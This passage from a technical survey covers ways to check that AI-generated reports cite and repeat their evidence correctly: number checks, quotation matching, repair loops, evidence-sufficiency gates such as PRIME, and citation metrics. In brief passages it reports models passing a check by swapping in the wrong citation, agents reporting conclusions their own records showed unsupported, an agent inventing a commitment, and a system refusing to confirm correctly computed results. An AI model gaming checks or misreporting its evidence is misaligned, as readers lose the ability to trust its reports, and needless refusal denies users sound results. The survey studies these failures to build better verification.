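MFA-01 contains only the numbers 14 and 220, so the scoped check rejects 9. The pooled check gets weaker as the registry grows, because each new record adds numbers that any claim may use. The scoped check still accepts "220 accounts have no second factor", because 220 is in the record. To prevent that, the claim would have to cite a field within the record, such as the count of accounts without a second factor.

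*Vibe-Trading* (Wu, Li and Huang, 2026) tested this difference directly. Its system helps AI agents research trading strategies and ties every result to the run that produced it. The test used two synthetic backtests, which simulate a strategy on past data, and took four performance measures from each, such as the Sharpe ratio (return relative to risk). For each measure in each run, the researchers wrote one valid claim, one that used the other run's number, and one with an invented number, for 24 claims in total.

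The full check accepted all eight valid claims and rejected the eight with invented numbers and the eight with numbers borrowed from the other run. A value-only lookup, which pooled the numbers from both runs, also rejected the invented numbers but accepted all the borrowed ones. When the researchers left the backtest files out of the evidence, the full check rejected even the valid claims. The researchers wrote the claims themselves, so the test shows how the checks behave but not how often a model borrows a number in practice.

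Vibe-Trading also handles derived numbers. In the access review, 14 divided by 220 is about 6.4%, a figure that appears in no record. Wu and colleagues have the model declare the expression for such a number, and the program checks the arithmetic and that each input comes from admitted evidence. Files that the model has written or edited don't count as admitted backtest results.

A report can take the correct number from the correct run and still give it the wrong unit. In a separate trial, both of the system's reports on option prices gave the right value for theta, which measures how fast an option loses value as time passes, but described it as an annual figure when the tool had calculated it per day. Wu and colleagues propose attaching units to each result in a form that a program can compare with the report.

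*Reducing Detail Hallucinations in Long-Context Regulatory Understanding via Targeted Preference Optimization* (Liu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) lists units as one of five details that models get wrong in regulations. The examples in the table come from that paper. The last column gives the result of a bare number check, which only tests whether each number in the claim appears in the source.

| Detail | Source | Model's version | Number check |
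|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | At most 70.0 MPa | At most 75.0 MPa | Fail |
| Unit | 70.0 MPa | 70.0 bar | Pass |
| Scope | Stationary storage | All storage systems | Pass |
| Obligation | Operators "shall" hold a certificate | Operators "should" hold one | Pass |
| Condition | Applies when pressure exceeds 50 MPa | Condition omitted | Pass |

The unit error is large, since 70 MPa is 700 bar. A program can catch it if the registry stores the unit in its own field and the claim declares one. It could check obligation words the same way, against a short list such as "shall", "should" and "may". Scope and conditions are harder to check because they can take any wording. Dropping a condition also removes its number from the claim, and a check that looks only at the numbers present won't detect the omission.

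### Matching quotations

A program can check a quotation by searching the cited record for the quoted words. A language model is less dependable at this. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested models on legal citations after moving some of them to the wrong page of the same court case. When GPT-5 wrongly accepted a moved citation for a passage containing a quotation, the quoted words were missing from the cited page 92% of the time. In about two-thirds of such mistakes, the models wrote that the page "expressly states" the point or used similar words.

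The simplest program accepts a quotation only if the record contains exactly the same characters. This rejects quotations because of a line break or a curly apostrophe, so many systems add looser rules. *GRACE* (2026), a dataset of questions about Canadian law, shows why lawyers in particular need them. Its model often joined the opening words of a provision to the relevant subparagraph and left out the text between. A plain search would have classified these legitimate quotations as fabricated. The software tries an exact match first, then ignores spacing and formatting, then strips section notes and closing punctuation, and finally looks for each fragment separately. It discards a question if any fragment of its quotations still can't be found.

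However, joining fragments can reverse a source's meaning. Suppose a policy reads "Administrators need not use a second factor on test systems but must use one on live systems." A model could quote it as "Administrators need not use a second factor … on live systems." Both fragments appear in the policy, in the right order. A program could limit the length of the gap or show the reader the omitted words.

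Approximate matching has a similar weakness, because a threshold low enough to allow copying errors will also allow a missing "not". *OpenNovelty* (2026), a system that assesses whether research papers are original, splits the quotation and the source into tokens, doubles the count of tokens that match, and divides the result by the combined length of the two texts. It accepts a quotation whose confidence score exceeds 0.6. By the ratio alone, the quotation "MFA is required for administrators" would score 10/11, or about 0.91, against the source "MFA is not required for administrators".

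In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked fourteen models 222 synthetic questions about clinical guidelines and told them to follow each claim with a verbatim quotation. A program checked whether each quotation was copied correctly, accepting exact matches, small formatting differences, and quotations with an ellipsis in the middle. A judge model, which agreed closely with two human annotators, then decided whether the accepted quotations supported every part of the claim. The table shows results for four of the models.

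| Model | Quotations that match exactly | Quotations accepted under any rule | Claims with an accepted quotation | Claims fully supported by it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.5% | 100.0% | 98.0% | 37.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 97.4% | 98.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 73.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 44.8% | 69.0% | 56.5% | 24.9% |

Accurate copying is nearly solved for the larger models, but they still make claims that their quotations don't fully support. Opus 5 copied more accurately than GPT-5.4 but supported half as many of its claims. Unsupported claims usually included details missing from the quotation. For example, Opus 5 recommended low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy, but the quotation covered only the aspirin and its dose.

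Most of the missing evidence was in the guideline sections that Opus 5 had read. When a judge model searched those sections, the share of supported claims rose to 85.1%. Zhang and colleagues also found that most models improved when the prompt required a quotation for every point in the claim, although a gap remained. A quotation check therefore confirms that the quoted text appears in the source, but the reader still has to compare that text with the whole claim.

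### Repairing a failed claim

When a claim fails a check, the software can return it to the model for correction, as in Torres and colleagues' anti-money-laundering system. Besides the cited keys, their verifier checks that amounts, dates, chronological order and any comparisons with thresholds agree with the evidence. If a total conflicts with a transaction record, the model receives a message identifying that record and writes a corrected assessment.

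In the full system, 3% of outputs contained wrong numbers or dates. The rate was 6% when the system retrieved evidence but didn't test how decisions changed with it, and 11% when it retrieved no evidence. Torres and colleagues applied the same verifier and repair step to all three versions, so these figures don't show how much repair helped. The data were also synthetic, so they may lack the contradictions and gaps of real bank records.

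Repair encourages the model to pass the check, but a claim can pass and still be false. Suppose the program reports that 9 does not appear in MFA-01. The model could change the number to 14, which would be correct. It could also keep the number and cite ADM-02 instead, and the false claim would then pass. *VeriFin* (2026), which checks calculations from company filings, counts a repair as successful only if the new answer passes the check and matches a known correct answer. That standard is useful for testing a repair step before deployment, but a live system has no known correct answers to compare against.

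A repair can also break something that was correct. *InfoAgent* (2026), a system that makes infographics, reruns its checks after each proposed change and rejects the change if any critical check that had passed now fails. For a written report, this means rechecking every claim, not just the one that failed.

Repeated attempts take time and may achieve little, as the second pass with Sonnet showed. *FinNextAssist* (2026), a financial research assistant, returns failed items to the model for at most two rounds. It then marks any that still fail as unsupported and leaves them visible, so the reader can see that something is missing.

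### Dropping or replacing a failed claim

VERITYGATE drops every claim that still fails after repair, which sometimes leaves the reader with no claims at all. After repair, 24.7% of GPT-4o mini's explanations had no passing claims, compared with 1.3% of Sonnet's. Dropping one claim can also change the meaning of those around it. If a report says that three administrator accounts are unused and the next claim says that two of them are emergency accounts, dropping the second claim makes the finding look worse than it is.

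The default result when a check fails can favour one conclusion. *OpenNovelty* uses quotations to support judgements that an earlier paper undermines a claim of originality. If it can't verify the quotation, it automatically reverses the judgement. An error in copying the quotation could therefore make unoriginal work look new. A third status, such as "not verified", would avoid this.

When a check fails, Vibe-Trading first tries to correct the reference, fetch further evidence or have the model revise its draft. Once it reaches the limit on these attempts, it removes unsupported figures and checks what remains. If that also fails, it returns a fixed fallback message. In four trials with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, all the saved results were numerically exact, but Vibe-Trading released the full answer in only one. In two others it released answers with figures removed, and in the fourth it declined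 to confirm results that it had calculated and saved correctly. Wu and colleagues recommend recording refusals like this separately from justified ones, such as refusing to calculate when a required input is missing.

A template can be more helpful than a fallback message. For MFA-01, code could fill in the sentence "[count] of [total] active accounts have no second login factor". The result will always match the record, but someone has to write a template for each type of evidence, and templates can't easily explain how several records relate. Gupta suggests using templates when too few of an explanation's claims pass. But the study didn't compare the models' explanations with templates, so it can't show how much the models' prose added.

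### Reassigning the key

Software can also keep the claim and look for a better citation. *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) describes a system that uses language models to turn legislation into executable rules, such as rules on who qualifies for British citizenship. The model attaches a source reference to each rule, and code looks it up in the legislation. If the reference is missing or invalid, the system finds a source for the rule using embeddings, which represent texts as lists of numbers so that software can measure how similar they are.

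This fallback can create a wrong citation. If a claim about password reuse cited the non-existent key PWD-05, a similarity search would probably return MFA-01, since both texts concern logins. As with masking, the claim would then pass the membership check, which would have rejected PWD-05.

Simpson and colleagues guarantee that their software executes a rule exactly as written, but not that the rule reflects the law. Subject experts test the rules by writing cases with known outcomes. A rule could pass these tests while citing the wrong clause, so the citations need a separate review. Reviewers could start with the citations that came from a similarity search if these were marked.

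Reassigning the citation can still be worthwhile if the claim is sound and only its citation is wrong. *CiteFix* (2025) matches each statement with the retrieved documents after generation. Matching by keywords and context increased the share of correctly cited facts by 13.6% relative to the uncorrected answers. Matching with a language model increased it by only 7% and took about a hundred times as long.

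It is difficult to decide when no source fits a claim. *AtomCite* (2026) addresses this for page citations in long documents by either moving the citation or removing the claim. On a synthetic test set where only 34.3% of citations were correct, it raised that share to 87–90% and kept about 92% of the correct claims. It acted on at least 97% of naturally occurring errors, but found the right page for only 51–59% of the citations that needed moving. *CiteFix* was also good at moving citations in this comparison, but it could not remove fabricated claims.

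Some corrections only affect the form of a citation. *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) describes code that fixes mismatched brackets, fills in missing citations and replaces file names with web addresses so that an automatic scorer will count the citations. Fixing a bracket is harmless, but filling in a missing citation is riskier because the code doesn't check whether the source supports the sentence, and readers may infer from the higher score that it does.

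### Letting code insert the number or quotation

Many of these failures arise because the model copies a value that code could insert from the registry. *Deterministic Quoting* (Willison, 2024) describes a technique by Matt Yeung for medical documents. Each retrieved passage has a unique reference, which the model writes in place of the quotation. Ordinary software then looks up the passage and inserts it, so the model can't alter the quoted words. The software displays the passage in a distinct style so that readers can tell it from generated text.

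For structured data, the symbolic references of Torroba Hennigen and colleagues do the same for single values. In the access review, the model could write:

```
{{MFA-01.missing}} of {{MFA-01.total}} active accounts
have no second login factor.
```

The reader sees 14 and 220, and can point at either number to see which field it came from. The model could write 9 by mistake only if it named the wrong field. Code controls the format, so the model could not produce a mismatch between, say, 2400.0 and 2400.00.

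Inserted values must fit the grammar of the sentence. In English, a mismatch such as "1 accounts" is a minor error, but other languages change the inserted word itself. *Generating Diverse and Verified Synthetic Clinical Notes with Labels by Construction* (2026) describes software that inserts German names into artificial medical notes. The code, not the model, adds the genitive ending that turns "Fehling" into "Fehlings". It also records where each inserted name begins and ends. A report generator could use the same method to link every inserted value to its record without searching the finished text.

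Code can also replace a wrong value after generation, if it has the correct one. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) compared ways to detect errors in models' statements about chemistry. For molecular formulas, a rule-based checker found 92% of the errors, and a judge model found 71%. The checker was also the only method that supplied a reference value to insert. But only 51% of the statements it flagged were wrong, compared with 86% for the judge, so automatic replacement could overwrite correct statements.

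*Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) proposes a compromise in which the model still writes the number but tags it with the identifier of a stored value. Before displaying the answer, software compares the number with that value and adds a verification mark if they agree or a warning if they don't. Untagged numbers appear without a mark. The software checks each number against only the value its tag identifies, so another record's number can't pass by accident.

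The publisher of the data can choose how strict the comparison should be. Solatorio's options are exact equality, rounding, equivalent forms such as "5K" for 5,000, and a tolerance for numbers preceded by words like "about". In one example, the database gave economic growth in the Philippines as 5.69201612823412%, and the model reported 5.69%. Under the exact rule, the software displayed a warning beside the model's figure, even though it was correctly rounded.

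The rounding rule needs more care. As Solatorio defines it, a written number v matches a stored number v* at d decimal places if

round_d(v) = round_d(v*)

If the check rounds both numbers to whole numbers, a stored value of 5.7 matches 6, as intended, but it also matches 6.4. Requiring v = round_d(v*), which rounds only the stored value, would accept 6 and reject 6.4.

Whether code inserts a number or checks it, the model still writes the words around it, so it could place both fields from MFA-01 in a sentence that reverses their meaning. Willison notes the same limit for quotations, since the model may choose a misleading passage or invent details in the text around it.

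## Deciding whether the evidence is enough for a finding or recommendation

A claim can cite an authorised key and repeat the record's numbers correctly but still depend on evidence it doesn't cite. Some systems therefore specify in advance which combinations of evidence are enough for each claim, and a program withholds any claim that doesn't have a complete combination.

### Why one valid key may be too little

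In the access review, the finding "Log retention breaches policy" needs two records. LOG-03 gives the actual retention period, 30 days, and POL-04 gives the required one, 90 days. Neither is enough alone, because showing a breach requires comparing the two periods. A type rule like VERITYGATE's could require a policy record for this finding, but a claim citing only POL-04 would satisfy that rule.

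*ClaimReceipt* (2026), which concerns evidence from tests of AI agents, defines sufficiency exactly. Let τ be a complete run, c(τ) the true value of claim c for that run, and φ_E(τ) what the evidence E retains of it. E is sufficient for c when

for all τ₁, τ₂: φ_E(τ₁) = φ_E(τ₂) ⇒ c(τ₁) = c(τ₂)

Evidence is enough for a claim only if the claim has the same value in any two situations that look the same in the evidence. LOG-03 alone fails this test, because 30 days of logs would breach a 90-day policy but comply with a 14-day one. Claims about a whole group also need a list of what should be in it, drawn up before anyone knows the results. Without such a list, records of individual accounts can't establish that the review covered every account.

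Two relevant records may still not be enough evidence. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) gives the example of a claim that an account exceeded a limit, which requires the account's value, the limit that applied, and the units and timing of both. Similarly, if POL-04 took effect a week after the measurement in LOG-03, both records could be accurate even if no breach occurred.

Models often reach the right decision without giving all the grounds for it. In *RGDT-Bench*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked six open-weight models to decide cases under written rules, such as contract terms and regulations. They specified which rules and facts each justification had to contain, which passages were required together, and which alternatives were equally acceptable. On average, 40.2% of the correct decisions had incomplete grounds, and the best model's rate was 24.8%. In one illustration, two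 explanations correctly reject a claim, but one relies on a missed deadline that a waiver had excused instead of the valid ground, a lack of coverage. The scoring was somewhat strict, since it failed about a fifth of the justifications that human reviewers considered complete.

### Writing the requirement as sets of records

A developer can write a requirement as a list of sets of evidence, any one of which is enough. Suppose a later access review adds two records. HR-06 shows that the owners of the three unused administrator accounts have left, and OWN-07 contains their managers' confirmation that nobody needs the accounts.

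| Finding | Sufficient sets of records |
|---|---|
| Log retention breaches policy | {LOG-03, POL-04} |
| 14 accounts breach the login policy | {MFA-01, POL-04} |
| Three administrator accounts are no longer needed | {ADM-02, HR-06} or {ADM-02, OWN-07} |

Let R(c) be the list of sufficient sets for claim c, and let Z be the set of keys the claim cites. The program accepts the claim when S ⊆ Z for at least one S in R(c). This rule checks only the keys, so if the system kept logs for 120 days, a false claim of a breach could still pass by citing both LOG-03 and POL-04. The requirement therefore also needs conditions on the values. For this claim, the period in LOG-03 must be shorter than the period in POL-04.

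The organisation should fix these requirements before anyone reads the evidence. Otherwise, a reviewer or model that finds HR-06 missing could decide that it was never necessary. *Record Sufficiency* draws on earlier work about claims such as "a person approves every external email". That work requires the policy, scope, relevant records, the people or systems that write them, and the decision rule to be settled beforehand. The claim is then supported, contradicted or undecidable. The third result is important because a missing record doesn't show that the claim is false. Records written only by the party under audit can't establish that nothing was left out, so it also matters who writes them.

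### The extra premise in a recommendation

A recommendation needs a rule or goal that connects the facts to an action. LOG-03 and POL-04 support "Extend log retention to 90 days" if the organisation intends to follow its policy. Someone who thought the policy excessive could accept both records and recommend changing the policy instead. Intending to follow the policy is not enough to support "Delete the 14 accounts", because POL-04 requires a second factor on every account, and adding one would satisfy it just as well as deletion. That recommendation also needs a rule about when to delete an account.

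Kim (2026), in *From Forecasts to Auditable Reports*, gives an example from South Korean housing guarantees, under which a public institution repays a tenant's deposit if the landlord defaults. For one type of housing, the forecast rate of guarantee accidents was 23.71%, which was 9.21 percentage points below the recent average. A fixed rule labels any fall of at least 3 points "Down", so that finding was correct. But the average loan-to-value ratio of 87.38% and falling lease prices were reasons to keep watching, and a recommendation to close the review would also need a rule about when a review may end. Kim's system leaves that decision to analysts and doesn't allow the language model to make causal or policy claims.

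New details can also overturn a recommendation that was reasonable on the original evidence. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (2026) calls this "conditional warrant", meaning that the context as given supports the recommendation but some reasonable refinement of that context does not. For example, closing an unused administrator account may be sensible until someone learns that it is reserved for emergencies. A good rule would include that exception, and if nobody has checked whether it applies, the report should state it as a condition.

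### PRIME: routes, a ledger and a gate

Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *PRIME*, built a complete system around requirements of this kind. An AI agent checks records against an organisation's requirements, while a separate program, the runtime, controls what the agent may report. In their example, a company accepts a report of a software vulnerability for investigation if it has a description and either

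- a severity rating and an advisory that a curator has reviewed, or
- a link to a published security advisory.

Each complete combination is an evidence route. The possible conclusions are ordered by strength, from "the report has a description" to "the report is ready for investigation".

The runtime fixes the routes and stores their hash before it enables any checks. The procedure that produces the routes can read which fields exist but not their values. Khosravi and Huo tested this on 70 pairs of cases that differed only in their hidden evidence, and the routes were identical in every pair. When they gave the procedure the true values and the answer key, the routes differed in 78.6% of pairs.

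During the review, the runtime records each condition in a ledger as true, false or unknown. Let P(d) be the routes for conclusion d, and let z be the current ledger. The authorised conclusions are

Auth(z) = {c : some route in P(d) is complete in z, for some d at least as strong as c}

A route to a strong conclusion thus also authorises every weaker one. If the agent finds that no curator has reviewed the advisory, the first route fails. The runtime then does not accept the report, but it can still authorise the conclusion that a description exists. It also notifies the agent that the second route is open and lists the checks that would complete it. If the agent stops too early, the runtime can run the remaining checks itself, a step called completion. The final answer comes from fixed templates, so the model doesn't write it.

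### Where a wrong conclusion can still come from

Khosravi and Huo proved a bound on the probability that the user sees an unjustified conclusion:

Pr(user sees an error) ≤ Pr(wrong rules) + Pr(wrong check result) + Pr(gate failure) + Pr(rendering failure)

The proof works backwards from an unjustified conclusion that reaches the user. If the renderer, which fills in the templates, didn't add the conclusion, the runtime must have released it. If the gate worked, the ledger must have authorised it. If every entry in the ledger was correct, the rules themselves must have allowed an unjustified conclusion. Every such error therefore involves a failure in the renderer, the gate, the ledger or the rules, so the probability of an error can't exceed the sum of the probabilities of these four failures.

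The last two terms are zero if the runtime records results faithfully, only the renderer produces output, and the renderer's text expresses only authorised conclusions. A software bug could violate any of these assumptions. In small tests, the renderer blocked all nine attempts to strengthen a conclusion's wording and all eight attempts to insert an unauthorised finding through a template's blank fields. The first two terms remain in every application, but developers can test them separately by comparing the rules with the intended standard and the check results with the source.

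### Results on 480 tasks

Khosravi and Huo built 480 tasks from public records of software vulnerabilities, clinical trials, drug recalls and company filings. Each task had three possible conclusions, worth 33.3, 66.7 and 100 points if the records supported them and zero if they didn't. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from 2024, with up to 20 tool requests per task.

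| System | Tasks with an unjustified conclusion | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Agent with the request and tools only | 13.0% | 17.9 |
| Agent also shown the requirements and its own check results | 26.7% | 38.0 |
| PRIME, refusing unjustified conclusions | 0% | 30.1 |
| PRIME, also directing the agent to open routes | 0% | 45.5 |
| PRIME, also running the remaining checks | 0% | 59.2 |

Showing the agent the requirements made it reach a conclusion more often, which raised both its score and its number of unjustified conclusions. It reported 67 conclusions even though its ledger recorded a failed check on every route to them. Under PRIME, the rate of unjustified conclusions also fell to zero for two other open-weight models, from 17.7% and 19.4% of tasks.

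The zeros were guaranteed because the tasks used the same rules for scoring and authorisation, and the checks were exact. The 26.7% rate also doesn't indicate what would happen in ordinary use, since the researchers built an unmet requirement into 199 of the tasks. The scores are more informative. Refusal alone lowered the score from 38.0 to 30.1, because the agent tended to stop at the first conclusion the gate allowed. Directions recovered that loss, and completion reached 59.2, the maximum that the records supported. Allowing weaker conclusions also mattered, since a version that could report only the strongest one scored 8.1.

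A simple script with no language model also scored 59.2. Khosravi and Huo accept that a script is a reasonable alternative when the location of the evidence is known and code can check it. In a harder version, each condition had three candidate fields. When the budget was just enough for the route that needed the least, PRIME without completion scored 51.5, against 40.3 for a script that tried the fields in order. With twice that budget, the script led by 58.5 to 48.8. The agent was therefore useful mainly when evidence was hard to find and checks were scarce.

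### When a model supplies the check result

Some conditions require reading prose, such as whether a clinical trial admitted only adults. Another 240 tasks tested the model's judgement of such conditions. The runtime accepted a judgement only if the model had opened the text and supplied an exact quotation from it. Even so, 30 of the 298 accepted judgements were wrong. PRIME reported unjustified conclusions on 4.6% of tasks, compared with 4.2% for the agent without a gate and 1.7% for PRIME without directions. Directions raised the rate because they prompted the agent to make more judgements, any of which could be wrong.

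The gate can't correct these errors because it tests only whether the ledger completes a route, and a false entry marked "true" completes a route just as an accurate one does. Khosravi and Huo therefore asked the same model for a second judgement, without showing it the first, and accepted a judgement only when the two agreed. Unjustified conclusions fell to 0.8%. The average score also fell, from 57.5 to 55.1, partly because 46 of the 65 judgements that the second check rejected had been right. The second check caught all 12 wrong judgements about clinical trials but only 7 of 13 about security advisories. Two judgements by one model aren't independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent judgements would be.

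### Tool-attested proofs and evidence grades

*Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning* (Ren, 2026) uses mathematical proof in place of a list of routes. Its system, EG-VAR, is written in Lean, a language in which a small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof. A model calls tools to look up values in a table, and for each successful call the runtime records the query, source and result in an attestation. The model then proposes a proof that the attested values imply the answer. The system marks the answer "verified" if the kernel accepts the proof and abstains if no proof succeeds.

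Only the runtime can create an attestation, and the only rule that produces verified evidence requires one. The model can't turn something it remembers into verified evidence, however confident it is. The system also has three lower grades, "supported", "plausible" and "speculative". Software may lower a grade but never raise it, so

grade(conclusion) ≤ the lowest grade among its premises

In the access review, a breach derived from LOG-03 and POL-04 could be graded "verified". If the argument also relied on a model's merely plausible guess about why retention was short, the conclusion could be graded no higher than "plausible". But a grade isn't a probability. If a conclusion needs ten independent premises, each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is only about 60%, yet the rule would allow the conclusion the same grade as each premise.

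Ren first tested 120 unambiguous questions about tables, with formal versions prepared in advance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered all 120 correctly under EG-VAR and 114 with the same tools but no proof. In a second test, Ren changed values in the tables so that they contradicted well-known facts. When the changes were drastic, Sonnet followed the table in all 20 cases under EG-VAR and in 16 of 20 with only the tools.

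Performance fell when the model also had to translate each question into a formal statement. Sonnet then got 84.2% of the 120 questions right and mistranslated 3.3%, while Claude Opus got 87.5% right and mistranslated 1.7%. Most of the remaining cases were ambiguous questions, abstentions or failures to finish a proof. The kernel can't detect a mistranslation, because a proof of the wrong statement can still be valid. It also relies on audited rules that connect table cells to facts about the world, and a wrong rule could lead it to certify a false claim. These errors correspond to the wrong rules in PRIME's bound, so formal proof reduces mistakes in the reasoning, but its starting points still need to be checked.

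### Correct labels without authorisation

A system can score well on correctness and still act without enough evidence. In *Label Agreement Does Not Measure Authorization*, Sabbaghziarani, Baker and colleagues (2026) studied agents that matched columns from two schizophrenia datasets to common labels. The evidence was often weak. For example, one column contained diagnosis codes of 0 and 1, with no record of which meant schizophrenia.

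The agent had to check a label that another system had proposed for each case, then choose whether to accept it, recover from an error, abstain or refer the case to a person. The researchers ran the same 230 cases with the proposal hidden and with it visible. An unsafe attempt in the table is one that would commit to a label without enough evidence.

| Model and proposal | Label agrees with reference | Action agrees with reference | Unsafe attempts |
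|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-12B, hidden | 85.7% | 40.9% | 37.8% |
| Gemma4-12B, visible | 87.0% | 83.0% | 19.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, hidden | 60.0% | 26.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, visible | 72.6% | 37.4% | 35.2% |

Gemma became much better at choosing actions, though its labels hardly changed. Qwen made more unsafe attempts even as its labels improved. Measuring only the labels would have hidden both changes. Part of Gemma's gain may come from the test's design, because an agent that can't see a proposal can't respond properly to its errors. The researchers also based the reference answers on their own rules and ran each model only once per condition.

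Sabbaghziarani and colleagues put a deterministic gate after the agent to block labels without the required evidence. In one dataset, the gate left Gemma's diagnosis mapping unresolved, so none of the 157 participants had a usable diagnosis. The blocked mapping matched the label already in use for every participant. A sufficiency rule will sometimes reject a correct guess, and the organisation has to decide whether to accept such rejections to avoid relying on guesses.

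### Limits on how strongly a claim may be worded

Evidence may support a cautious claim about a result but not a stronger one. *ProCARE* handles this with two tests. The first traces a factual claim to a result file, the code that produced it, the study's specification and a profile of the data. The second checks the claim's type and wording against a policy for that study. If a claim fails either test, the system removes it or rewrites it as a limitation.

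| Type of claim | Evidence required | Wording the policy blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | A validated count, table or figure | Generalising beyond the patients studied |
| Association using a proxy measure | A valid proxy and a stated limitation | "The treatment caused" |
| Causal or comparative | Stated design assumptions, a plan for adjustment and a suitable method | A causal claim based only on description |
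| Safety or cost | Detailed safety records or direct cost data | Naming specific adverse events when the data show only whether one occurred |

For a national health survey that examined each person once, the policy allows claims about associations but not about change over time. In 36 tasks on liver-cancer data, 6% of the full ProCARE system's factual claims were unsupported, compared with 26% without the evidence certificates. The coding agents Codex and Claude Code had rates of 14% and 16%. The checker's standards came partly from ProCARE's data profile, which may have favoured it. Passing both tests shows only that the study recorded the assumptions and used a method that the policy accepts, not that a causal claim is true.

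### What sufficiency rules cost

Someone has to write the rules, and mistakes in them affect every report. Khosravi and Huo had Qwen2.5-32B convert a US regulation on reporting clinical-trial results into a set of routes. A script then applied the routes to 1,999 real registrations and produced a conclusion for 92.4% of them. In 70 cases, or 3.5%, the conclusion was stronger than an independent tracker's verdict. The rules omitted the deadline extensions available to trials that file a certification, and 55 of the 70 cases involved such a filing. A second set of rules, written by a coding assistant, had a lower error rate of 1.8% but produced a conclusion for only 26.3% of registrations. Writing rules is easier to justify when many reports will use them, as in a quarterly access review, than for a single investigation.

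Some judgements don't reduce to rules of this kind. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) restricts its test of adequate evidence to yes-or-no findings about specific events, such as whether an action had the required authority. It excludes fairness, robustness and transparency, which describe patterns of behaviour or call for evaluation. An access review could set rules for finding a breach of the log policy, but a person would have to judge a claim such as "Administrators manage their accounts responsibly". The report can record that judgement under the person's name, so that readers don't mistake it for a measurement.

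Like most templates, PRIME's are also poor at relating several records to each other. The blanks in its 13 templates accept only identifiers, numbers, dates and short quotations, so they couldn't be used to explain how a retention problem and three unused accounts together make an intrusion harder to investigate.

Kim tried a compromise in which code fixes the facts and their order while the model writes the sentences. Across eight models, the share of reports with exactly the right figures for the direction of risk was 70.8% with raw data, 87.5% with a list of permitted facts, and 100% when the system also prescribed the order. The compromise leaves room for explanation, but any sentence the model writes could still go beyond the evidence. In a survey of 51 analysts and other practitioners, 88.2% found a sample report helpful, but only 62.7% agreed that it helped them detect errors or overstatements.

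## Measuring whether the cited evidence supports the text

After a claim passes the mechanical checks, a person or a model still has to judge whether the records it cites support it. Both make mistakes, so a support rate means little without the judge's error rate.

### From a finished text to a set of verdicts

The evaluation has four steps:

1. Split the text into claims that each make one statement.
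2. Look up every cited key and retrieve its record.
3. Compare each claim with its records and judge the support as full, partial, none or contradicted.
4. Count the claims that cite nothing, and report them separately.

In the access review, evidence key ADM-02 records that 3 of 9 administrator accounts have been unused for 90 days. Each claim below cites only that key.

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
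| Three of the nine administrator accounts have been unused for 90 days. | Full |
| Three administrator accounts have been unused for 90 days because their owners left. | Partial |
| Administrators choose long passwords. | None |
| Most administrator accounts have been unused for 90 days. | Contradicted |

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021) gives the usual definition of support, which it calls "Attributable to Identified Sources". In *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) restate the test as whether a statement is true based solely on the cited passages. A judge must therefore reject a claim that the cited record doesn't establish, even if the judge knows it is true, and accept a claim that accurately repeats a false record.

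The definition first covers standalone propositions, then sentences that depend on context. A sentence such as "Three of them are unused" has to be rewritten to state what "them" refers to before anyone can compare it with a record. In an example from Wallat and colleagues, an answer attaches two citations to the single word "novel", so it is unclear what the sources are supposed to support.

The second step must retrieve the original record, not a summary of it. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) traces errors through teams of AI agents that research a topic together. In one case, a search agent supplied an invented commitment along with real web addresses. A second agent copied both into its notes, and the final report summarised the notes accurately. A judge who compared the report with the notes would have found the report fully supported.

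### Citation recall and precision

Schreieder and colleagues found 300 evaluation metrics in the literature, so a report should define the ones it uses. Among the best known are the two citation measures in ALCE, the benchmark that Gao and colleagues built. Let s be a statement, C the set of passages it cites, and φ(P, s) the verdict of an entailment model, which is 1 if the text P entails s and 0 otherwise. Then

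recall(s) = 1 if C ≠ ∅ and φ(C, s) = 1, and 0 otherwise

A citation c is irrelevant if it can't support the statement alone and the other citations can manage without it:

φ(c, s) = 0 and φ(C \ {c}, s) = 1

The precision of c is 1 if recall(s) = 1 and c is not irrelevant, and 0 otherwise. ALCE averages recall over statements and precision over citations. Suppose the access review produced these four statements, in which every cited key is authorised.

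| Statement | Keys cited | Recall | Precision of each citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system keeps logs for 30 days, but policy requires 90. | LOG-03, POL-04 | 1 | 1, 1 |
| 14 of 220 active accounts have no second login factor. | MFA-01, ADM-02 | 1 | 1, 0 |
| Former employees still control three administrator accounts. | ADM-02 | 0 | 0 |
| Staff often reuse passwords. | None | 0 | Nothing to score |

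Recall is 50% (2/4) and precision is 60% (3/5), although all five cited keys are valid. LOG-03 and POL-04 count as relevant because the first statement needs both. ADM-02 adds nothing to the second statement.

Recall combines two failures, since a statement scores zero whether its citation is missing or fails to support it. In this example, coverage is 3/4 and the support rate among cited statements is 2/3, so recall is their product, 50%. Reporting coverage and the support rate separately is more useful, because the two failures need different fixes.

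ALCE also has no category for partial support, which can make its precision score unfair. *ALiiCE* (2024) describes a sentence with two claims and two citations, where one source supports the whole sentence and the other supports only the second claim. ALCE counts the second source as irrelevant, even though citing it is reasonable. Scoring each claim separately removes the problem.

An answer can have a high citation score without being useful. Gao and colleagues found that a system could get almost perfect citation scores by returning the top search result and citing it, so ALCE also measures fluency and correctness. They also generated four answers per question and kept the one with the best automatic recall, which raised ChatGPT's recall on the ASQA questions from 73.6% to 84.8%. Human ratings confirmed that citations improved, but part of such a gain can come from selecting answers that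 the automatic judge wrongly accepts, so a different judge should score the final output.

### Counting uncited claims

Calculating coverage requires deciding which sentences need a citation. Gao and colleagues counted nearly all of them, since few sentences in their answers were pleasantries. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* uses a language model to decide for each sentence. In an evidence-keyed report with separate claim fields, every claim needs a key, so this decision is needed only for the prose that links the claims.

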